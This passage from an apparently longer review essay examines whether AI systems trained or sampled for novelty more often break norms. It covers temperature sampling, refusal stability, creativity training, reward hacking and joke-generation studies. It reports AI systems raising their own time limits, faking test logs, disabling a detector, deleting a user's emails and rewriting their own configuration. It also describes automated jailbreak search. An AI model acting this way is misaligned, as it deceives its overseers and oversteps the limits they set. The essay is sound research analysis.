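Some newer systems can modify their own programs, so they can also change the limits their designers set. The AI Scientist is a system of language models that proposes research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. Its designers limited each experiment to two hours. When one experiment ran out of time, the system edited the code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it added a command that made its script launch itself repeatedly until it crashed.

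Changing a time limit that the operators had imposed is a small breach of an injunctive norm. The designers asked the system for novel ideas, but novelty probably had little to do with the breach. The edit followed a timeout and let an ordinary experiment finish. A system told to repeat well-known experiments would have had the same reason to make it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to novelty search. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of its versions. It chooses which version to modify next partly by test scores and partly by how few descendants the version already has, which favours unexplored lines. Some versions faked logs of tests they had not run. When the researchers tried to have the system fix this, one version achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

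This is more serious than sliding on the hips, because it disabled a check. But its perfect score came from the detector, and the preference for unexplored lines did not reward the cheating. That preference may have helped the search reach this version, as in NetHack. To find out, researchers would have to rerun the system and select by test scores alone.

Sheth and colleagues cite two reports about OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act as a personal assistant, as early signs of what open-ended systems might do. In one, the assistant began deleting a user's emails after its memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask first. In the other, it scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. However, neither report involves a reward for novelty. The deleted emails illustrate the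 danger of losing an instruction, which could also happen to an assistant doing routine work.

### Does creativity require giving up control?

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) make a general argument, independent of these cases, that creative systems are hard to control because designers influence them so indirectly. A designer can reward an image classifier for accuracy, but can't specify a stream of inventions in advance, and so has to reward something that might lead to them, such as survival in a simulated world. If the search produces agents that learn, those agents may also develop drives of their own.

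Evolution illustrates both gaps. It selects for survival and reproduction rather than for intelligence itself, yet it produced intelligent people. People in turn want things like sugar and sex, and they use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this isn't simply a failure, since much of what is valuable in human life, including justice and art, exists because people don't devote themselves to having as many descendants as possible.

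To explain the trade-off, they compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, which speeds up discovery but may spread better ways of making weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists may study and share, which limits those side effects but probably slows progress.

The comparison is persuasive about the extremes, but Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on what happens between them is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, so people can sometimes reshape what an open-ended process has produced. But the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and failed to control it.

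The argument is also more about predictability than badness. If designers have only indirect influence, they will get more results they didn't intend, but these could be welcome or unwelcome, so the share of unacceptable results won't necessarily rise.

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable, so a safety assessment made today can't be relied on indefinitely. They start from Hughes and colleagues' definition, under which an open-ended system's outputs keep getting harder to predict for an observer who stops learning. By contrast, they say, the fixed reward in ordinary reinforcement learning gives some basis for predicting what the system will do.

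The inference about old assessments is sound for an observer who stops learning. But under the same definition, an observer who keeps learning predicts better, so the argument supports repeated assessment more than it supports pessimism. Sheth and colleagues also recommend continuous evaluation. The contrast with fixed rewards is weaker, because the boat had a fixed reward and nobody predicted its behavior in the lagoon.

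They also describe an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two makes the third worse. They give examples but no proof. Like Varshney's limit on novelty and quality, such a trade-off would constrain only systems already doing as well as possible.

In the experiments with game maps, enforcing validity reduced variety in some conditions but not in others. When the program combined pairs of parents, an average of 52% of tiles differed between two valid small maps under plain novelty search, but only 40% under the minimal criterion. Keeping two populations and selecting both for novelty brought this back to 52%, with more than three times as many valid maps. When the program used mutation alone, the figures for all the methods were between 58% and 61%. So some of the lost variety came from how the constraint was enforced, and the two-population method avoided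 it. A computer can check this constraint exactly, and vaguer norms may reduce variety more.

One reply from those who think open-endedness is necessary is that fixed goals aren't safe either. Stanley and Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that objectives are misleading for any sufficiently ambitious task. Dharna and colleagues connect this to their own cases, in which optimising hard for a fixed measure often produced behaviour that satisfied the measure but defeated its purpose. On this view, replacing open-ended search with a fixed goal would exchange one source of unwelcome surprises for another. This is a good reply to anyone who treats fixed goals as safe, but it doesn't show that open-ended search produces fewer violations.

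Sheth and colleagues discuss three further replies:

- Groups of open-ended agents may develop cooperative behaviour without anyone imposing it. Sheth and colleagues answer that cooperation in controlled experiments may not last in long, loosely constrained runs.
- Open-ended search can make other systems safer, for example by finding varied attacks on a language model so that developers can fix the weaknesses. They accept this, but point out that it doesn't make the search itself safe.
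- Safety limits may be unenforceable, or may hold back valuable discoveries. They respond that they want early analysis of the risks and not broad restrictions on development.

The second reply has the most practical support. Samvelyan and colleagues built a system called Rainbow Teaming that searches for varied prompts that make language models give unsafe answers. It builds new prompts from those that score well for unsafety, so it produces harmful material by design, and its results are little evidence of whether seeking variety alone would do the same. Some of its prompts also caused the program judging the answers to class safe ones as unsafe, which filled the archive with attacks that didn't work.

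The two sides overlap. Lehman helped invent novelty search and also co-wrote the 2020 paper on its dangers. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues argue that open-endedness is essential for superhuman AI, but they also raise safety concerns about it.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a simple benchmark for this dispute, in which novelty search must discover as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. To test for drift with the same set-up, researchers could leave out the prohibition, run the search with parents chosen for novelty and again with parents chosen at random, and compare the number of crashes. A simulated crash is only a stand-in for a norm violation, but replacing the wall with a simulated pedestrian would bring the test much closer to a real norm.

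## Language models sampled or trained for the unexpected

A language model can produce unexpected text without new training, because raising its temperature setting makes it choose improbable words more often. Researchers can test the same model on the same prompts at several temperatures, which gives a cleaner comparison than most experiments with game-playing agents or evolved robots.

### How temperature works

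A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can begin its reply to a harmful request in three ways.

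| Opening | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 99.0% | 90% | 70.3% |
| Changes the subject | 1.0% | 9% | 22.2% |
| Starts to comply | 0.01% | 1% | 7.4% |

A refusal remains the most likely opening at every temperature, but the rarest opening is about seven times as common at temperature 2 as at temperature 1. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token.

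High temperatures also produce gibberish, because a vocabulary contains a huge number of tokens that make no sense in a given place. Suppose that at temperature 1, one sensible token has a probability of 99% and 10,000 senseless ones share the other 1%. At temperature 2, the senseless tokens together have a probability of 91%. Newer sampling methods therefore discard the least likely tokens before sampling, with a cut-off that depends on how spread out the model's probabilities are. Filtering out incoherent text this way lets researchers look for norm violations among outputs that are surprising but still make sense.

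### What high temperatures do to answers and refusals

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) used such methods to test seven publicly available models at temperatures of up to 2. They chose 2,650 prompts from three safety benchmarks. About half were requests a model ought to refuse, and the rest were harmless ones, which these benchmarks include to catch models that refuse too much. The researchers recorded each model's greedy answer and then drew ten samples at each temperature. Three AI classifiers labelled the answers by majority vote.

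When the greedy answer was harmless and not a refusal, only 0.72% to 1.40% of samples at temperature 2 were harmful, depending on the model. This selection makes the rate look higher. Since every greedy answer in this group was harmless, any harmful sample counts as a change for the worse, including one the classifiers mislabelled. But the answers were at most 128 tokens long, so the researchers would have missed any harm that came later. The rate at temperature 1 for the same prompts would show how much of the harm comes from the higher temperature.

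Refusals were less stable. When a model's greedy answer was a refusal, 91.9% of the samples at temperature 2 were still coherent refusals, averaged over the models and benchmarks. Some of the rest were gibberish. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts that a model refused greedily, at least one of the ten samples was coherent and did not refuse. Some of these prompts were harmless and the model should have answered them, so losing a refusal isn't always bad.

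If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal in each sample, about 57% of prompts would lose it at least once in ten samples. The real figures are lower, partly because gibberish doesn't count as a coherent answer. The rest of the gap suggests that the lost refusals are concentrated among prompts the model was already close to answering.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) found the same kind of concentration. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Averaged over the four models, the label varied across the five attempts for 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The changes at temperature 0 were probably due to small rounding differences in the graphics processors, and partly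 to the judge's inconsistency.

The unstable prompts were mostly borderline cases. In an exploratory analysis, Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 requests involving copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. It is often unclear whether reproducing a text breaks a norm, and random sampling has the most influence where the model's training gave it no clear answer.

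Labels can also change for the better. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of responses. Larsen suggests this may be because responses at higher temperatures were less coherent and engaged less with the request. In these models, less stable refusals did not lead to more full compliance overall. The two rates from Howard and colleagues leave out prompts for which a model's greedy answer is harmful but a sample at a higher temperature is a refusal. A measurement of drift has to include those prompts too.

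### Why refusals are easier to lose

Howard and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. On harmful prompts from one benchmark, 87 of its 91 greedy refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of its samples for refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening. The others refused in different words, and an internal feature associated with refusal was active about half as often in these refusals.

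However, a model's tendency to refuse depends on more than those words. In all seven models, a simple classifier using the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt predicted almost perfectly whether the greedy answer would be a refusal. This may be why most samples at temperature 2 were still refusals, even when the usual wording was lost.

A model usually has to make several improbable choices that fit together to give a harmful answer to a harmless question. If a question about cleaning products led to a dangerous answer only after three such choices, each with a probability of 5%, this would happen once in 8,000 samples. The measured rate of about 1% is much higher, but some of the benchmarks' harmless prompts may be close to dangerous subjects, and the classifiers make mistakes. Still, the example shows why randomness weakens a learned refusal more easily than it produces a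 harmful answer to a harmless question.

Safety training makes a model unlikely to comply with harmful requests, so violations should be more common among its surprising answers to those requests than among all its answers to them. Its surprising answers to harmless requests are mostly odd rather than norm-violating. If a study pools the two kinds of request, its enrichment ratio (how much more common violations are among surprising answers) will depend heavily on the proportion of each.

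Howard and colleagues also showed that a model can keep its refusals without giving up varied answers. Their method first generates the beginning of a greedy answer. If it looks like a refusal, the model finishes and returns it. Otherwise, the program discards it and samples at the high temperature. This raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%, while at least 98.1% of the prompts that the model would have answered under greedy decoding still got ordinary high-temperature sampling.

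### Asking for unlikely answers

Temperature affects one token at a time. A user can instead ask the model directly for answers it would rarely give. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a prompting method based on this idea.

They were trying to solve mode collapse, the tendency of aligned models to give nearly the same answer every time. For example, when they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state, it said California about 95% of the time. They attribute part of the problem to the people whose preferences developers use for training, because people tend to prefer familiar text. Zhang and colleagues model an annotator's rating as the answer's true usefulness $r(y)$ plus $\alpha$ times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, $\pi_0(y)$. Standard preference training then leads to

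$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{g}\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad g = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the base model. Among equally useful answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to $1/g$. Suppose $g$ is 2 and four equally good story ideas have base probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. After training, these become about 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%.

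The researchers tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers that annotators had rated equally correct. Annotators tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65 for two base models.

This theory also gives reason to expect that a model can become more varied without becoming less safe. The preference for familiar text affects the exponent $g$, while a harmful answer is unlikely mainly because its usefulness $r(y)$ is low. Reversing only the exponent's effect would spread probability among the good answers and keep most of the penalty on harmful ones. Raising the temperature is less selective because it weakens both the preference for familiar text and the penalty on harmful answers.

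The method changes the prompt. The user asks for five stories about a bear instead of one, with a probability for each, and can specify that each probability should be below 10%. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the method weakened safety by giving six models 353 harmful prompts. The models refused 98.22% of them when asked directly and between 97.45% and 97.91% with three versions of the method. The largest drop, 0.77 percentage points, is fewer than 3 of the 353 prompts per model and smaller than the differences between models. The refusal rate was even lower, at 97.20%, when the researchers asked for several answers without mentioning probabilities. If the small drop is real, it may come from asking for several answers rather than from asking for unlikely ones.

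This is good evidence that the method weakens refusals only slightly. But the test used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't answer the other part of our question, whether unlikely answers to harmless prompts break norms more often than likely ones. The method would make that easy to study, because each answer comes with a stated probability. Researchers could collect thousands of short stories, have people mark the cruel or insulting ones, and compare how common those are among stories with high and low stated probabilities.

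They would need to check that the stated probabilities correspond to actual frequencies. When models named US states, the probabilities they stated, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web pages. The same may not be true of stories.

Zhang and colleagues' test of factual accuracy has a similar gap, because it didn't measure the accuracy of the unlikely answers that their new method was designed to bring out. On 300 factual questions, the models were right 31.0% of the time when asked directly. With the new method, the answer to which a model gave the highest probability was right 32.9% to 34.8% of the time, so the method didn't make a model's best guess worse.

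### Training on surprising answers

Training can have more lasting effects than a prompt or a sampling setting, because it changes the model's probabilities themselves. The usual technique is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It shows the model pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Ismayilzada and colleagues weight each pair by its creativity scores, including the one for surprise. If $w$ is that weight, $y^+$ the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one, training minimises the average of

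$$-\,w \,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)} - \beta \log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the model in training, $p_0$ is the same model before this stage, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If surprise is the only score used, a pair whose preferred answer has a surprise score of 0.9 counts nine times as much as a pair whose preferred answer has a score of 0.1.

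The raters still decide which answer the model learns to favour, which limits the effect of surprise alone. However, they judged creativity, and a creative answer can still be cruel or dangerous.

The researchers trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on about 42,000 pairs. Most versions trained with creativity scores produced more novel, diverse and surprising outputs than a version trained on the same pairs without the scores. Adding the quality score improved quality but reduced the gain in the other targeted property. In blind comparisons of sentence completions, people chose the version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise together more often than any of the four alternatives, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o.

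The main evaluation did not measure harm, but in their ethics discussion Ismayilzada and colleagues report that their models seemed more likely to give unsafe or toxic responses, even to prompts that did not ask for them. This is the most direct sign of drift from any of these experiments on language models, though it is only an impression, with no counts. The training data may also explain it, because it included answers to tests of malevolent creativity, which are unsafe by design. A model that learns from such answers may become more toxic whether or not the training favours surprise.

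Comparing models from the same project could separate the two explanations. The version trained without creativity scores learned from the same pairs, including the malevolent ones. If it gave fewer toxic answers to ordinary prompts than the version trained for surprise, the scores would be at least partly a cause of the toxicity. Repeating the training without the malevolent answers would then show whether training for surprise increases toxicity even without them.

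Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, left the DPO formula as it was and changed how they chose the pairs:

1. The model writes many answers to one prompt, and a reward model scores each for quality.
2. The program puts the answers with scores near the top of the range into one group and those near the bottom into another. A setting $\rho$ determines how much of the range each group covers.
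3. The most unusual answer in the top group becomes the preferred one, and the least unusual answer in the bottom group becomes the rejected one.
4. The model trains on this pair in the ordinary way.

One of their measures of "unusual" is the answer's surprisal under the model itself. Suppose five answers score 10, 9, 8, 4 and 2, and $\rho$ is 25%. The scores span 8 points, so each group covers 2 points. The top group contains the answers scoring 10, 9 and 8, and the model learns to prefer the most surprising of them, even if it scored 8.

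This resembles novelty search with a minimal criterion, but the standard is relative. If all the answers to a prompt are poor, the best of them still qualify for the top group.

When Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to invent a person, it named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. Their training method made the invented people much more varied. When asked for five story keywords, their model gave answers that were 74.6% more diverse than those of a model trained with ordinary DPO, but scored 6.4% lower on quality.

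They also varied how strongly the training favoured unusual answers. The table shows the results when Llama wrote 16 one-paragraph stories for each title from the keywords.

| Source of the keywords | Different words in 16 stories | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.161 |
| Ordinary DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| New method, $\rho$ = 1% | 709 | 0.164 |
| New method, $\rho$ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
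| New method, $\rho$ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

Testing for drift requires this kind of comparison, with a violation rate in place of the quality score. The main experiments did not measure harm, and Lanchantin and colleagues expected no significant social implications. Writing keywords and one-paragraph stories also gives a model little opportunity to produce harmful content.

The task of inventing people would have been better for testing for enrichment. Any correctly formatted answer counted as good, so the program chose among valid answers only by how rare their names, cities and occupations were. A simple test would have been to check whether the rarer occupations were more often criminal or insulting.

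### Costs in usefulness and accuracy

Researchers have measured how much novelty reduces usefulness and accuracy more often than they have measured harm. In *CreativityNeuro*'s ratings of unusual uses for everyday objects, usefulness correlated at −0.49 with originality and −0.64 with surprise. Even the stronger correlation means that surprise accounts for only about 41% of the variation in usefulness, so many ideas could be both surprising and useful.

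Losing accuracy is closer to violating a norm than losing usefulness is. The paper's method, which strengthens weights linked to creativity, lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by an average of 3.13 percentage points across six models. The researchers then tried to protect this knowledge by leaving unchanged the weights important for a sample of MMLU questions, but accuracy fell by a further 0.71 points. They conclude that a model's creative and factual abilities are entangled in the same weights.

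However, the wrong answers on MMLU are not necessarily surprising. Changing the weights affects everything the model does, including tasks that don't call for creativity. A control that strengthened an equal number of randomly chosen weights would show how much of the damage is specific to creativity.

In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss of accuracy when they used reinforcement learning to improve creative writing. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with different rewards, then counted the summaries and answers to questions that contained claims the source text did not support.

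| Reward | Creative-writing score | Summaries with unsupported claims | Answers with unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.95% | 7.34% | 3.29% |
| Writing quality only | 43.35% | 24.31% | 2.66% |
| Accuracy only | 9.74% | 0.72% | 0.98% |
| Both, with no writing reward for inaccurate text | 27.54% | 1.08% | 1.02% |

Rewarding only writing quality more than tripled the share of summaries with unsupported claims, but slightly reduced the share of inaccurate answers to questions. The writing reward covered helpfulness, relevance and conciseness as well as novelty, so we can't tell how much of the change is due to novelty. Yu and colleagues also ran each experiment only once and used their own model to detect unsupported claims.

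Length may explain part of the result. The summaries from the model trained only for writing kept getting longer during training, and a longer summary has more chances to include an error. If each sentence had a constant 2% chance of containing an unsupported claim, 8% of four-sentence summaries and 25% of fourteen-sentence summaries would contain at least one. Readers would still get inaccurate summaries more often, but the cause would be a reward for length.

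The loss of accuracy can also depend on the size of the model. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* trained three models on a simplified version of Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue that links several words on a board and another guesses which ones. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model did better on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, but it solved 20 of 30 competition mathematics problems, down from 24. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, went from 13 solved problems to 17, but the variety of words it used in a test of unrelated words fell by half. With so few problems, a difference of four could be partly luck.

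After training, the largest model also broke the rules of a word puzzle more often. The puzzle requires players to sort 16 words into four groups, using each word once. The trained model broke this rule 17 times and the original 7 times. The researchers blame overthinking, since the trained model wrote much longer chains of reasoning. When they turned the reasoning off, both versions solved the same share of puzzles. Training rewarded success in the game, not novelty, so this isn't evidence that rewarding surprise encourages rule-breaking. It does show that a model can become more creative and break more rules for a reason unrelated to how surprising its answers are.

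### Exploration bonuses and graders

In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader often checks whether a language model's answer is correct. A model that exploits the grader, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem, is reward hacking. None of the experiments above counted such exploits in the same model trained with and without an exploration bonus, so they don't show whether a bonus makes exploits more or less common.

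There are reasons to expect either result. An exploration bonus could help a model find an exploit, as may have happened to the NetHack agent that learned to hallucinate its goal. For example, the Codenames models each produced about 235,000 responses during training. If an exploit had a one-in-a-million probability per response, the chance of it appearing at least once in such a run would be about 21%. If a bonus made it ten times as likely in each response, that chance would rise to about 91%. Once the exploit appears, the ordinary reward can reinforce it.

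Capping the bonus, as *Count Counts* and *CDE* do, wouldn't prevent this, because a grader that wrongly marks the exploit as correct gives it the full reward.

A bonus that shrinks with repetition could also make exploits less common. As with the boat in the lagoon, it would give the model some incentive to try other solutions, including honest ones. This incentive is weak if the bonus is small compared with the reward for a correct answer, and it disappears if each rewording of the same trick counts as new.

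The closest evidence comes from the experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which summaries grew steadily longer when the model was rewarded for writing quality alone and became shorter when it was rewarded for accuracy alone. Yu and colleagues treat length as a possible sign that a model is exploiting its judge. Neither reward included a separate bonus for novelty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of novelty.

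Researchers could run a direct test by deliberately leaving a loophole in the tests for a set of programming problems, then training several copies of a model on those problems with bonuses of different sizes, including no bonus. They would use a second, hidden set of tests to identify the exploits. They should record both how soon each copy first used the loophole and how often it still used it at the end of training, because a bonus might make the model find an exploit sooner but also make it more likely to abandon it.

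## Humour: surprise and offence measured together

People expect a joke to surprise them, and many jokes also offend someone, so researchers can measure surprisal and norm violation in the same outputs. Few of the experiments on stories or reasoning problems did this. A joke also has to make sense to be funny, so selecting for funniness should remove most gibberish.

### Why jokes surprise and why they offend

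Incongruity theory, now the dominant account of humour in philosophy and psychology, holds that people laugh at things that violate their expectations, as when a punchline breaks the expectation created by a joke's set-up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* gives an example from Mae West: "Marriage is a great institution, but I'm not ready for an institution." Some psychologists add that the listener has to resolve the incongruity, here by noticing that "institution" has two meanings. One of them, Thomas Schultz, calls an unresolvable incongruity "nonsense".

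Surprisal is a rough measure of incongruity. In *Uncertainty and Surprisal Jointly Deliver the Punchline* (2020), Xie, Li and Pu average it over the tokens of the punchline:

$$S(x,y) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the set-up and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the punchline's tokens. The averaging corrects for length.

Funny text tends to be less predictable. *Dark & Stormy* (2025) cites earlier findings that humorous headlines are harder for language models to predict, and that replacing improbable words with more probable ones can remove the humour. *Pun Generation with Surprise* (2019) scored sentences by how surprising a word is in its immediate context compared with the whole sentence. This score correlated strongly with people's ratings of funniness.

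But a broken expectation isn't enough to make something funny. The philosopher James Beattie pointed out in 1779 that fear, pity or disgust can prevent laughter. Warren and McGraw (2016), in *Differentiating what is humorous from what is not*, note that researchers have used "incongruity" to mean at least four things: surprise, juxtaposition, atypicality and violation. New Hampshire Public Radio (2016), reporting on their work, noted that a surprisingly bad event can be tragic instead of funny.

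Their alternative, benign violation theory, holds that people are amused when something seems wrong or threatening and, at the same time, acceptable. In *Benign Violations*, McGraw and Warren (2010) gave 66 people four short scenarios, each in a version that broke a moral norm and a version that didn't. Participants reported laughing at 44% of the violations and 5% of the other versions. The table shows how participants reacted to the violations.

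| Scenario | Called it wrong | Laughed |
|---|---|---|
| The bride's mother pockets the staff's tips at a wedding | 94% | 32% |
| A man snorts his dead father's ashes | 82% | 38% |
| A woman sells her virginity online to help pay her family's debts | 78% | 45% |
| A pork company hires a rabbi as its spokesperson | 21% | 62% |

Across the four scenarios, the more people condemned an act, the fewer laughed at it. The theory predicts this if serious violations are harder to see as benign, though four scenarios are too few to establish a rule. Amusement also depended on the audience. In another experiment, the idea of a church raffling off a Hummer to attract members amused 92% of people who never went to church and 62% of those who did. Kant and Norman (2019), in *You Must Be Joking!*, argue that the theory therefore has to distinguish the teller's view of a joke from the listener's.

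If both theories are right, a system that selects its funniest jokes will favour surprising ones and mildly offensive ones, but these need not be the same jokes. For example, a pun can be very surprising but break only a convention of language.

### Fifteen million punchlines

The largest test of these predictions on language models is by Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*. They produced their jokes in four steps:

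1. They took a collection of about 540,000 jokes from Reddit and used a classifier to find the stereotypical ones.
2. They removed the punchlines, discarded every set-up that the classifier still flagged, and sampled 10,000 of the remaining neutral set-ups.
3. They had six open models write five punchlines for each set-up, at a temperature of 0.6.
4. They repeated this with instructions to speak exactly like a famous comedian, using 50 comedians in turn.

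The models were three sizes of OLMo 2 (7, 13 and 32 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. They wrote 300,000 punchlines without a comedian's persona and about 15 million with one. In one example, a model combined a pun on "bar" with the stereotype of the drunken Irish.

Two kinds of model then scored the jokes. Specialised models, each trained for one task, predicted how many upvotes a joke would get on Reddit or detected stereotypes or toxic language. A general language model labelled each joke as not funny, amusing or hilarious, and used three labels each for stereotypes and toxicity. Neither kind measures humour very precisely. The upvote predictor's scores, for instance, correlated at about 0.5 with the actual figures, so they accounted for only about a quarter of the variation.

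### Funnier jokes were somewhat more offensive

The table shows how often the general language model called a joke hilarious.

| Level | By stereotype | By toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Subtle or mild | 67.9% | 90.5% |
| Strong or severe | 80.9% | 83.0% |

Jokes with strong stereotypes or either level of toxicity were rated funnier, but subtle stereotypes made no difference. Mildly toxic jokes were rated highest, as benign violation theory would suggest. Across all jokes, funniness correlated at about 0.10 with stereotype and 0.21 with toxicity, so toxicity explains only about 4% of the variation in funniness labels.

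The published percentages also allow an estimate of the effect of keeping only the jokes rated hilarious. The share of jokes with strong stereotypes would rise from about 16% to 18.4%, a factor of about 1.15, and the share of toxic jokes would rise from about 35% to 42%, a factor of 1.2. Neither factor could exceed about 1.4, because the rater called about 70% of all jokes hilarious. A stricter rater might have produced a bigger effect.

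Jokes with strong stereotypes also made up 18.4% of those labelled not funny, but only 6.3% of the merely amusing ones. The stereotypes seem to have made jokes more likely to either succeed or fail, so avoiding failures alone would not lead a system to favour them.

The upvote predictor's scores showed the same pattern. For each set-up, Dogra and colleagues kept the punchline with the highest predicted score. Among these jokes, strongly stereotypical ones scored about 7% higher on average than non-stereotypical ones, and severely toxic ones scored about 7% higher than non-toxic ones. (The gains of 10% to 21% in the paper's abstract are the largest for individual models.) Dogra and colleagues argue that stereotypes caused the higher scores, since the models wrote several punchlines for the same set-up. But they compared only the top-scoring punchlines, which belong to different set-ups, and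 some subjects may attract both stereotypes and upvotes. A better test would compare stereotypical and non-stereotypical punchlines for the same set-up, which their data would allow.

A breakdown of OLMo 2 13B's jokes supports this doubt. Jokes with gender stereotypes had the highest average score, at 0.780. Jokes that mentioned a group without stereotyping it scored 0.746, almost the same as jokes with religious stereotypes (0.747), while jokes that mentioned no such group scored 0.669. Jokes with racial stereotypes scored lowest, at 0.612. Much of the apparent reward for stereotypes may therefore come from mentioning certain groups at all.

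The comedian personas raised the average toxicity rate by about 5 percentage points according to both raters. They raised the stereotype rate by 4 points according to the specialised classifier and by 1 point according to the language model. Dogra and colleagues acknowledge that some of these comedians are known for edgy material, so the models may simply have imitated them well.

People judged funniness in only one part of the study. That part used satirical headlines that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model had written from serious ones. Stereotypes appeared in 21% of the 117 headlines that people found funny (about 25) and 13% of the 158 that they didn't (about 21). This gap is suggestive, but with so few headlines it could be due to chance. Toxicity rates were nearly equal, at 85% for the funny headlines and 84% for the others.

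### Offensive jokes were not always more surprising

Dogra and colleagues expected offensive punchlines to have higher surprisal, because safety training should make them improbable. They calculated average surprisal per token with Xie, Li and Pu's formula.

| Level | Stereotype, OLMo models | Stereotype, other three models | Toxicity, all six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
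| Subtle or mild | 2.79 | 2.73 | 3.19 |
| Strong or severe | 2.76 | 2.75 | 2.81 |

Strongly stereotypical punchlines were slightly less surprising than neutral ones under the OLMo models and slightly more surprising under the others. If surprise was measured with natural logarithms, as is usual, a typical token in the stereotypical punchlines was about 7% more probable under the OLMo models and about 10% less probable under the others. The OLMo result comes from the smallest and largest models, because the figures for the middle one hardly changed.

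Selecting for funniness and for surprisal can therefore favour different jokes. OLMo 2 32B is the clearest case. The language-model rater labelled 78.9% of its strongly stereotypical jokes hilarious, compared with 66.7% of its non-stereotypical ones, but the strongly stereotypical jokes had lower surprisal (2.70 against 2.85). Selecting the model's funniest jokes would tend to increase the share of strong stereotypes, while selecting its most surprising ones would probably reduce it.

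Dogra and colleagues suggest that stereotypes are embedded in what the models learned about humour. They also acknowledge the simpler explanation that stereotypes are predictable in any kind of text. Either way, a model can assign a high probability to a stereotype, in which case a reward for surprisal would discourage it.

The toxicity results are better evidence for the thesis. In all six models, mildly toxic punchlines were the most surprising, followed by severely toxic ones and then non-toxic ones. The ranking by funniness was the same, so selecting for either surprise or funniness would favour toxic jokes here. However, severely toxic jokes were less surprising than mildly toxic ones, so a stronger reward for surprise would not necessarily produce more severe toxicity.

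These averages don't give an enrichment ratio, which depends on whether violations are more likely than other outputs to pass a cut-off for "surprising". Toxic jokes could be more surprising on average even if the most surprising punchlines were harmless absurdities. The low temperature also means the sample contains relatively few of the rare punchlines a novelty objective would reward. The researchers describe calculating surprisal from the set-up alone, but a punchline that is unexpected as the continuation of an ordinary sentence may be predictable as the answer to a request for a joke.

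They also measured uncertainty, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Average uncertainty rose from 2.74 in non-stereotypical punchlines to 2.93 in strongly stereotypical ones. The rise was smaller in the OLMo models, and the middle-sized one showed no net change.

Training on surprise doesn't reliably make jokes funnier either. In the master's thesis *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, Lange (2026) trained a language model to write captions for New Yorker cartoons. The reward combined a score from a model of human preferences with a measure that balanced surprise against relevance to the cartoon. The captions were no funnier than the same model's captions before this training, and some versions of the reward led to degenerate text. In 920 rankings, people strongly preferred human-written captions. Lange concludes that the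 rewards detected incongruity but not whether a caption resolved it. Counting insulting captions before and after this training would be an easy way to test for drift.

### How far to trust the labels

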